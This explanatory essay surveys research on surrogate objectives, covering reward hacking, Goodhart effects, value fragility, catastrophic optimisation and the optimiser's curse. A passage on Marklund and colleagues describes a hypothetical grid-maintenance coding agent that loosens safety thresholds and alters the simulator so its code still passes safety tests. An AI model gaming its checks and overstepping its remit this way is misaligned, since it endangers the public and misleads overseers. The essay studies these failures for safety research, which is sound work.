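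Checking every pair would defeat the purpose of having a model, since confirming one close comparison takes as many experiments as settling it without the model. Auditors therefore have to sample, but testing candidates at random is misleading because the search tends to choose overrated candidates, whose scores are inflated. Suppose a random audit finds that the model badly overrates only 1 per cent of candidates. In the worst case, the search chooses an overrated candidate whenever the pool contains one, which happens 63 per cent of the time with a pool of 100.

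The remedy is to audit the selection itself. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, tests only the one the model picks, and repeats. After about 300 rounds without a failure, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model overrates fewer than 1 per cent of its picks. An audit of randomly drawn candidates would need to establish that the model overrates no more than one candidate in 10,000, which by the same arithmetic takes about 30,000 tests. It could also reject a safe model whose errors all lie among candidates the search would never choose.

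A champion can perform as well as predicted and still be far from the best in its pool. To check for this, Ma and Zhao compare each champion with one fresh candidate and count how often the candidate is better by more than *ε*. This audit takes many more experiments than certifying that champions are as good as predicted. In one of their examples, with pools of 100, it took at least 5,990, compared with about 250 for certification. They also prove that no other audit could reduce the number of experiments by more than a modest factor in the worst case.

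They tested the method on problems where they could look up every true answer. One set contained 1,728 configurations of two standard machine-learning programs, and they trained a program with each configuration and measured its performance. The other was a public collection of 15,625 neural-network architectures for recognising images, with recorded accuracies. Across 432 surrogate models, the newcomer test had a rank correlation with regret of 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 when they limited it to 120 rounds. The correlation for *R*² was as low as 0.33 on the architectures. Searches using models that had passed an audit also needed 25 times fewer evaluations than random search to find top designs, or 14 times fewer in a campaign for 100 designs when the evaluations used for training and auditing were included. A more efficient search without a surrogate might have narrowed that advantage.

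A model has to be audited again after retraining, even when the recipe is unchanged, because an audit of one model is little guide to its successor. Ma and Zhao trained two models by the same recipe on the same kind of data, and random audits found that they overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of candidates. In pools of 1,000, one model's top choice was never overrated and the other's always was. The model's own predictions cannot replace the audit. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that counts predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate with complete confidence, without running any experiments.

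Trust in the surrogate also has to be renewed when the task or the supply of candidates changes. Ma and Zhao audited models on one set of images, switched to two harder sets, and repeated the audit, which again took 120 evaluations. All 24 renewed certificates held. When they instead shifted the candidates towards weak architectures, the old certificates held until roughly a fifth of the supply had changed. A real laboratory would not know how far its supply had drifted, so it would have reason to renew early.

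These tests all involved machine-learning tasks, where true answers are easy to collect, so they have not shown the savings in a chemistry laboratory. The newcomer test can also fail a perfect model, because it counts a better newcomer against the model even if the model would have chosen it. The guarantees cover one choice at a time, but many AI systems make long sequences of choices in which an error in one affects the next.

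### Rewards for AI agents

For a system that acts over many steps, the option to evaluate is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a surrogate reward could be completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under one function but a lower value under the other, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. If a surrogate and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher surrogate value can't lower the true value.

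Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the surrogate is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. The kitchen would stay dirty, but a higher score would never mean fewer clean rooms. If the owner rewards only the attic, the surrogate becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

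Even the safe version stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the surrogate that rewards the attic and bedroom, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the surrogate ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Any surrogate that usefully simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable on such a set.

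The proof relies on a simple structure. The value of a policy *π* is

*J*(*π*) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*)

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *F*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function is a set of weights on these frequencies. If two sets of weights differ in more than scale, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that change.

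The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, as well as two smaller sets that might seem safer, policies that score close to the maximum and policies that are almost free of randomness. A separate argument extends the result to the set of all policies that can depend on the past. The main exception is a finite set of policies, such as all those with no randomness in an environment with finitely many states and actions. For a finite set, there is always an unhackable surrogate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, showing that it fails if the frequencies for all the policies lie on a single line. Some infinite sets that contain no open set are also exceptions to the theorem.

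The theorem establishes that a harmful swap exists, but not how harmful it is or whether training would find it, so it doesn't follow that every surrogate will end badly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though nobody expects a robot to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

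Unhackability is almost the same as Ma and Zhao's rank preservation with *ε* set to zero. A tolerance above zero makes the standard more practical, because a surrogate that reverses only near-ties may be good enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bounds the size of reversals in a related problem, where the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than *δ*, and the agent plans about *H* steps ahead, then no reversal can be larger than about *δH*². With *δ* = 0.001, that limit is 0.1 for a plan of 10 steps and 10 for a plan of 100, so a model that is safe for short plans can be unsafe for long ones.

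*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, also treats unhackability as too restrictive. It starts instead with a surrogate that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. Under its definition, as set out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the surrogate is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. A surrogate can therefore be both correlated and hackable, because the correlation describes behaviour before optimisation and may not hold afterwards. The surrogate used for the heart-rhythm drugs had the same weakness, because the correlation came from patients who had not taken them.

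### Many requirements in place of one score

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the search for a single adequate surrogate with many specific requirements, training a system on some of them and testing whether it also meets requirements it has never seen. They suggest this for most tasks, but note that in mathematics the gap between the surrogate and the real goal can disappear, because a sound proof checker accepts exactly the valid proofs of a stated theorem. Machine-learning researchers already have a theory of generalisation, which describes how success on training examples carries over to new ones. The proposal treats alignment as the same kind of problem, with requirements in place of examples.

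Each requirement has a loss, a set of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random from a large population of them. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. With a single average score, the car could make up for bad emergency driving by imitating people slightly better on empty roads. Under the proposal, it gets no credit for exceeding the ordinary-road standard, so it can't make up for bad emergency driving this way.

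Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a fairly small test can give strong evidence that a system meets a standard. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to show that the system's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of requirements. By their formulas, the developer needs 120 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. A system that falls short of the standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 120. The result needs no assumption about how the system works or was trained.

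They also give a method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the previous model failed, and then combines the models by picking one at random for each use. The combination provably meets every training requirement, but only under the strong assumptions that a single model can meet practically all the requirements with room to spare, and that the training procedure comes close to the best possible result for every weighting. The first assumption fails if drivers, managers and residents contribute requirements that conflict. The guarantee also covers only the average over the combined models, so an individual model may still be dangerous. With 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient, each of which trains a new model, though fewer might do in practice.

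The test is the more useful half of the proposal, but results from medicine and design search suggest where it could mislead. Its guarantees all apply to the chosen population of requirements, so that population is itself a surrogate. A heart drug could meet a hundred requirements about rhythm and still kill patients if none of them concerned survival. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recognise that many near-duplicate requirements may still omit important matters. They suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system being tested.

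The certificate also counts every failed requirement equally, however much harm it does. If 2 per cent of a delivery firm's requirements concern pedestrians, routing software that badly fails all of those and meets the rest satisfies the 5 per cent standard. If it meets the rest comfortably, it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing all 120 tests. If it fails any, the testers will probably notice the problem. The firm could give the pedestrian requirements more weight or test them separately, but it would have to know in advance that this was necessary.

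The certificate also applies only to a system that the developer finished before the test. A developer who tries 20 unsatisfactory systems on separate tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, has up to a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one pass. The design searcher has the same problem, but here the candidates are whole AI systems and the surrogate is the test. A developer who revises a system in response to its results needs a new set of requirements, just as one who retrains a model needs a new audit.

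Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can estimate how well a finished system meets unseen requirements, but they have no useful bound on how many training requirements a modern neural network needs to meet unseen ones. They leave this as the main open question and observe that, even for ordinary examples, existing theory often gives bounds too loose to explain why large networks generalise as well as they do.

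## Why does optimisation sacrifice what the surrogate leaves out?

Leaving something out of a surrogate becomes dangerous when the scored and unscored things compete for the same limited time, money or attention. The easiest way to raise the score may then be to take these resources from whatever does not count towards it. Without that competition, an omission can be harmless. If a delivery firm scores driving time and ignores the colour of its vans, faster routes will not change the colour.

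Economists first studied this in employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several duties, some easier to measure than others. They mostly assumed that the worker's burden depends only on the total attention given to all the duties, so higher pay for one duty draws attention from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality. If it inspects the pieces carefully, workers may make good pieces but neglect the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job. Incentives for a duty should be weaker when the duties that compete with it for attention are harder to measure.

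They also found that employers can reduce the problem by dividing up the work. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-level thinking at a different time of day, a bonus for basic-skills test scores would not take time from the lessons in higher-level thinking.

A computer program's decisions involve trade-offs. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose user asks for fast code. Speed tends to go with good engineering when the agent makes an ordinary effort, but when it optimises hard for speed, it writes fast code that nobody can maintain.

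### A model with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this competition into a mathematical model, in which a robot changes the world on behalf of a human. The model makes these assumptions:

- A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*L*</sub>). Each number measures an attribute that the human values.
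- A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute *i* also has a floor *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, below which it cannot fall.
- True utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The surrogate is continuous and rises with each attribute that it counts, but it counts fewer than *L* of them.
- The robot moves smoothly through feasible states, and its surrogate score eventually approaches the highest feasible score, or grows without limit if there is no highest score.

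They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is very hard, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. In a simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers scored.

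Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the surrogate score, which doesn't depend on that attribute. This would reduce *C*, and the robot could use the resulting slack to raise an attribute that does affect the score. The new state would have a higher score, so the original state could not have been final.

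The argument applies to any method of optimisation that reaches the highest score, even if the robot has no wish to cause harm. But it holds only if every reduction in an omitted attribute frees up something useful, so it does not cover goods that support each other. For example, if tired drivers take wrong turns, a firm that cuts their rest may lose time, so optimising for driving time would preserve some of their rest.

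### A worked example

Suppose a school divides 100 hours of lessons between tested subjects, which get *a* hours, and everything else, which gets *b* hours. The true value of the lessons is √*a* + √*b*, but the surrogate counts only *a*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first hour in either category adds 1 to the true value and the hundredth adds only about 0.05.

| Tested subjects (*a*) | Everything else (*b*) | True value |
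|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the school starts at *a* = 20, moving an hour into tested subjects adds about 0.11 there and subtracts about 0.06 elsewhere. The gain and the loss are equal at *a* = 50. Beyond that point, each move subtracts more than it adds, but the surrogate keeps rising.

An inspector observing the rise in *a* from 20 to 50 would see true value increase every time the surrogate did. These data would be correct, but they would come from a period when tested subjects had too little time. Schools probably tend to adopt targets for things they have too little of, so such early success is likely and is weak evidence about what will happen later.

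The turning point is also hard to see. Between *a* = 40 and *a* = 60, true value changes by less than 0.1, which a small measurement error would hide. By *a* = 80 the school has lost everything it gained, although the surrogate has quadrupled. Nearly half of the fall from 14.1 to 10 comes in the last five hours.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments across a wide range of environments and reward functions, in which optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often reduced true performance.

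The example depends on diminishing returns. If true value were 2*a* + *b*, the school should spend every hour on tested subjects, and the surrogate would lead it to the best timetable. Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some extreme behaviour that looks like this kind of failure is optimal. In Armstrong's view, people fear extreme results because they know something about the true objective that they have not managed to include.

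### When the damage has no limit

The school can do no worse than 10 if it uses all its hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. The condition ignores the floors and requires that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and a true utility of at least *u* is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Roughly speaking, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*.

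By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every surrogate of the kind described and every omitted attribute *k*, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to *u* or lower whenever the floor of *k* is low enough.

The proof extends the earlier argument. Because the set of states worth at least *u* is compact, one of them has the highest surrogate score. If the floor of *k* is low enough, lowering *k* from that state leaves slack to raise an attribute the surrogate counts. The resulting state is feasible and scores higher than every state worth *u* or more. A robot that keeps moving towards the highest score must therefore eventually stay below *u* in true utility. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact, there is a surrogate and a path along which true utility keeps returning to *u* or higher.

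For example, suppose that true utility is −2<sup>−*a*</sup> − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, that *a* + *b* cannot exceed 0, and that both attributes start at 0, so utility starts at −2. The surrogate again counts only *a*. If the floor of *b* is −10, the robot stops at *a* = 10 and *b* = −10, where utility is about −1,000. If the floor is −20, utility falls to about −1 million. Each further unit taken from *b* roughly doubles the harm, while the benefit of another unit of *a* shrinks towards zero.

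Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give simpler conditions that guarantee compactness. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resulting increase in *C*. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must eventually approach zero. *U* and *C* must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the increase in *C* from raising an attribute must never become negligible. The theorem also assumes that nobody stops the robot or changes its surrogate while it optimises, and some of the paper's proposed remedies drop that assumption.

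### Neth's criticism

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why surrogates fail. Neth calls such failures "proxy failure", a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, in which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) see the same process in government, evolution and AI.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm when the floors are high. In Neth's example, which satisfies compactness, happiness *x* and beauty *y* cannot fall below zero, and 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> cannot exceed 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, but the surrogate counts only happiness. Optimisation ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each.

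The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a lower limit. For any *u* below that limit, every feasible state is worth at least *u*. Without the floors, the feasible states are unbounded, so the set of states worth at least *u* cannot be compact. Neth takes the same example and transforms utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The surrogate leads to the same poor result, but compactness no longer holds. Compactness also fails in the school example, since the school's true value cannot fall below zero.

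Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor.
- Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the starting state.

Because optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, the state that the surrogate favours cannot be the best one if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. The school meets both conditions. Its best timetable has 50 hours of other subjects, which satisfies Minimal Balance, and a timetable with none is worth at most 10, compared with 13.4 at the start, which satisfies Actual Balance. If the school had instead begun with 9 hours of each and left the rest idle, its starting value would have been 6. It would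 still end at 10, which is worse than the best timetable but better than where it began, so only Minimal Balance would hold.

Neth also measures the two losses. In the original school example, optimising the surrogate yields 4.1 less true value than the best timetable and 3.4 less than doing nothing. The school should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4.1 to find out its true objective and optimise that. This calculation needs a numerical scale for true value, whereas Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking.

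Few real systems meet the compactness condition as stated, because there is usually a limit to how bad things can get. A school, for example, cannot waste more than all of its pupils' time. Minimal Balance, by contrast, is almost always true. The best delivery plan includes some rest for drivers, and the best software is at least partly readable. But Minimal Balance implies only that fully optimising the surrogate would not produce the best result, which most designers already know.

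Actual Balance is the useful condition, and whether a system meets it depends on where the system starts. A website that replaces a chronological feed with one ranked by clicks probably meets it, since the old feed had some diversity and a feed with none would be worse. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. If its papers now have some significance, no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance. A relief agency that starts by delivering no food is different, because maximising the number of meals would improve on the starting point even if the agency served the same meal every day.

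A system can meet Actual Balance and still avoid the damage, because the result about floors requires smooth trade-offs and optimisation that runs to completion. A van can visit its stops in a large but finite number of orders, and the fastest is unlikely to be the most dangerous. Some hazards, such as turns across traffic, also take time, so the score already penalises them. Shift planning fits the result better, since every hour cut from drivers' rest is an hour available for deliveries. The heart-rhythm drugs do not fit at all, because the extra deaths came from a side effect and not from survival and a regular heartbeat competing for a limited resource.

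Neth acknowledges that these results describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance, and recommends validating a surrogate under the pressures it will face in use.

### Surrogates that leave almost nothing out

A natural response is to make the surrogate more accurate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how accurate it would have to be. In their model, developers compare an AI system's values with human values and release the system if the two are close enough. The system then makes the states it values more probable, more strongly as its optimising power grows. A surrogate is catastrophic if, for all starting probabilities and methods of optimisation, the expected human value of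 the result falls to the lowest possible level as that power grows without limit.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Of the four possible settings, people value three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A surrogate that gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1 is catastrophic. They prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic surrogate can pass the test if the test allows even one disagreement. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and the developers would have to be right about all of them. The test can allow more disagreements if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic surrogate has to be wrong about all of those and usually one more.

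Their strongest theorem concerns a continuous world, in which a state consists of *n* quantities between 0 and 1. The human value *f* and the system's value *g* are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The developers draw states at random from a continuous distribution, and require that

P(|*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| > *α*) < *β*

Here *α* is the tolerated disagreement, and *β* limits how often the disagreement may exceed *α*. Cross and colleagues prove that for every *f*, and however small *α* and *β* are, some catastrophic surrogate passes. They construct one by adding to *f* a spike that rises to 1 at the state people value least. The spike is so thin that random sampling would almost never find it. After some adjustments elsewhere, the spike is the only highest point, so an optimiser with enough power will end up there.

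A test that kept the disagreement below *α* at every state would rule this out, because the state the system ranks highest would then have a human value of at least 1 − *α*. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a less technical account of the research, accepts that some such tests would exclude the worst surrogates but doubts that anyone could carry one out, since a tiny region could contain a large disagreement.

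Counting every attribute is not enough either. Cross and colleagues consider surrogates that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing off against another at the wrong rate. They prove that some surrogate of this kind will lead to the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For instance, a restaurant's AI system that is rewarded for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might give up satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible. At the school, the surrogate 1.01*a* + *b* gives both kinds of lesson almost equal weight, but it is still highest at *a* = 100, where true value is only 10. The school would at least not waste any hours, because an idle hour would lower the score.

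These theorems all prove that bad surrogates exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that existence does not make them likely. They describe the function with the spike as unnatural, and expect most natural surrogates that pass a strict test to serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each possible function. Evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it. By choosing the language, a theorist can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as they like. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a sampled test cannot guarantee safety, but very little evidence about what any particular system will do.

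It also concerns unlimited power, and the danger at lower levels of power can be small. One optimiser in the paper multiplies the starting probability of each state by *e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup>, where *k* is its power and *g*(*x*) is the state's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, and that one of them, a disaster, scores 1 while the rest score 0.9. The disaster has about a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring at *k* = 69, a 50 per cent chance at *k* = 138 and a 99.9 per cent chance at *k* = 207. People watching such a system as its power grew might see nothing wrong until shortly before it became very dangerous.

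### The part that capability plays

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that almost any fixed consequentialist objective will lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them, as when developers reward a system for curing cancer rather than for imitating a doctor. Developers need such objectives if they want a system to do things that nobody knows how to do, but the system can then choose methods that nobody would have approved.

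Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first is run by an untrained neural network and has no information about the world or its designer's wishes. It would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent but has a randomly chosen objective. It would understand the world very well, and might rearrange it into something unrecognisable. They assume that the second robot does far worse by the designer's standards, and call a system's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *v* set between the two robots' levels of performance.

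Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that an objective must contain to keep a fully informed system above the threshold. In bits, it is

(1/*p*) × [*v* log<sub>2</sub>(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

where *q* is slightly above the expected true reward from optimising the best objective that ignores the designer's wishes. To find *p*, take the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and use the highest such chance for any outcome. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer fixes the objective without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be possible. One good outcome is not enough, so the objective has to serve as a contingency plan containing roughly 1/*p* of them.

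The size of this requirement depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much for a modern developer. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure for a coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula would give terabytes per outcome only if good outcomes were extremely rare.

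The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes are possible, and that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of another. This last assumption is hard to believe, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes of equal value and replaces *p* with the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a good group is as broad as "the lights stay on", a capable system can nearly always reach it and 1/*p* is close to 1. Their conclusion is convincing only if grouping outcomes by human values produces very narrow groups.

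Marklund and colleagues' account of capability depends less on these numbers. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. The result could be a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would struggle to get even one software change accepted. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign. Developers could correct this fault once they noticed it, but the researchers doubt that anyone could list all the possible faults in advance.

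A limited system may therefore do better than either a powerful one or a useless one. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. The system maximises its surrogate score multiplied by *λ*, which represents optimisation pressure, minus a penalty for departing from the best ignorant behaviour. However little information the designer can supply, some surrogate and some *λ* above zero will make the system do better than ignorant behaviour, provided only that the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof does not show how a designer could find the right *λ*.

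The theorems about catastrophe do not settle what happens with many current AI systems, which developers train for a limited time and then release without further learning. These systems do not explicitly optimise an objective while in use, although they might behave as if they did. The theorems also do not cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective as the system learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues consider this kind of correction a promising way to reduce the risk.

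## Why does a wider search pick out errors in the surrogate?

A surrogate can fail under a wide search even if it covers everything that matters and is right on average. Its scores still contain errors, and the highest-scoring option tends to have a large positive error. This happens even when nothing competes for the same resources.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company compares three investments that, unknown to its analysts, are all worth exactly zero. The analysts' estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a company that picks that investment and trusts the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With four investments the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed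 that it does not depend on the investments being equally good.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let option *i* have a true value *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> and an estimate *V*<sub>*i*</sub> that is right on average. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate, which the company chooses, and *b* the option that is truly best. Then *V*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>*b*</sub>, because *c* has the highest estimate, and *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> ≤ *μ*<sub>*b*</sub>, because *b* has the highest true value. Subtracting one from the other gives

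*V*<sub>*c*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>*b*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*b*</sub>

Which option is *b* does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero. The disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages at least zero. It averages more than zero if the errors ever lead the company to choose the wrong option, because *V*<sub>*c*</sub> is then higher than *V*<sub>*b*</sub>.

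The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then likely to win on merit. If the three investments are worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed. Errors that the options share also do less damage. If analysts compare several ways to develop one oil field and overestimate the oil in it, they will overrate all the plans, but the shared error will not favour the wrong one.

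### When a wider search still helps

The curse makes the winner's score too high, but the winner may still be a good choice. Suppose the options' true values vary as well, and that

surrogate = true value + error

where the true value and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the two have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more to a high score than the other. On average, then, half of any score is true value and half is error.

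| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The disappointment grows from about 1.8 with 100 options to 2.7 with 10,000, but the true value grows by the same amount. A wider search is still worthwhile if it takes few resources, though searching 100 times as many options adds only about 0.95 to the true value.

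Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates before choosing. The analysts start with a prior, a distribution of how much such options are usually worth, and use Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. In the example, this halves every score. The same option wins, but the company now expects the right amount from it. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. With the same prior, a score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. Ben-Haim objects that analysts may have no good way to obtain the prior or the distribution of the errors.

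*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that checking the winner with a second model trained on separate data can fail badly. Several countries use software to place refugees in cities where it predicts they will find work. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no placement policy could do better than random placement. A published method for choosing and evaluating a policy still estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent. Published estimates from real data ranged from 22 to 75 per cent.

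Using separate data for the two models removes the random errors they do not share, but not the errors they have in common. For instance, if few refugees from a small group have lived in a certain city, both models may pull their predictions for that group towards the average. If the city is a bad place for them, both models will overrate it, and comparing the two will not reveal the mistake. A safer method uses only real outcomes. Where past placements were random, evaluators can look at the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and give each person a weight that reflects how likely that placement was.

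Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers in one leading management journal used a model to evaluate the kind of recommendation it produces. The simulation does not show that the published gains for refugees were false. After hearing the criticism, one of those research teams established gains using a method that does not depend on a predictive model.

### Light and heavy tails

Very large errors are much rarer under some distributions than others. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the chance of an error above *x* falls as *x* grows. A tail is heavy if this chance eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail, while power laws have heavy ones. For example, if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, doubling *x* divides the chance by eight, however large *x* is.

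Suppose options have true values between 0 and 1, and the search keeps only those that score above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 6, an option worth 1 needs an error above 5 to pass, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 6. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to pass.

| Cut-off | Standard normal error | Exponential error with mean 1 | Power-law error (1/*x*³) |
|---|---|---|---|
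| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 291 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | about 108,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a stricter cut-off increases the advantage good options have in passing it. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, so a stricter cut-off brings no further improvement. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the cut-off rises, because an option that needs an enormous error to pass is almost as likely to get one if its true value is 0 as if it is 1. The options that pass a very strict cut-off are then hardly better than options picked at random.

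As a search widens, the true value of the option it picks can rise before it falls. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution and that the surrogate measures 999 options in 1,000 perfectly but gives the other one a positive error so large and variable that it outweighs any difference in true value. The option with the highest surrogate score then has an average true value of 1.5 in a search of 10 options and 2.3 in a search of 100. But a search of 1,000 will probably include at least one of the bad measurements, and the average falls to 1.2. With 10,000 options it is practically zero, the same as for a random choice.

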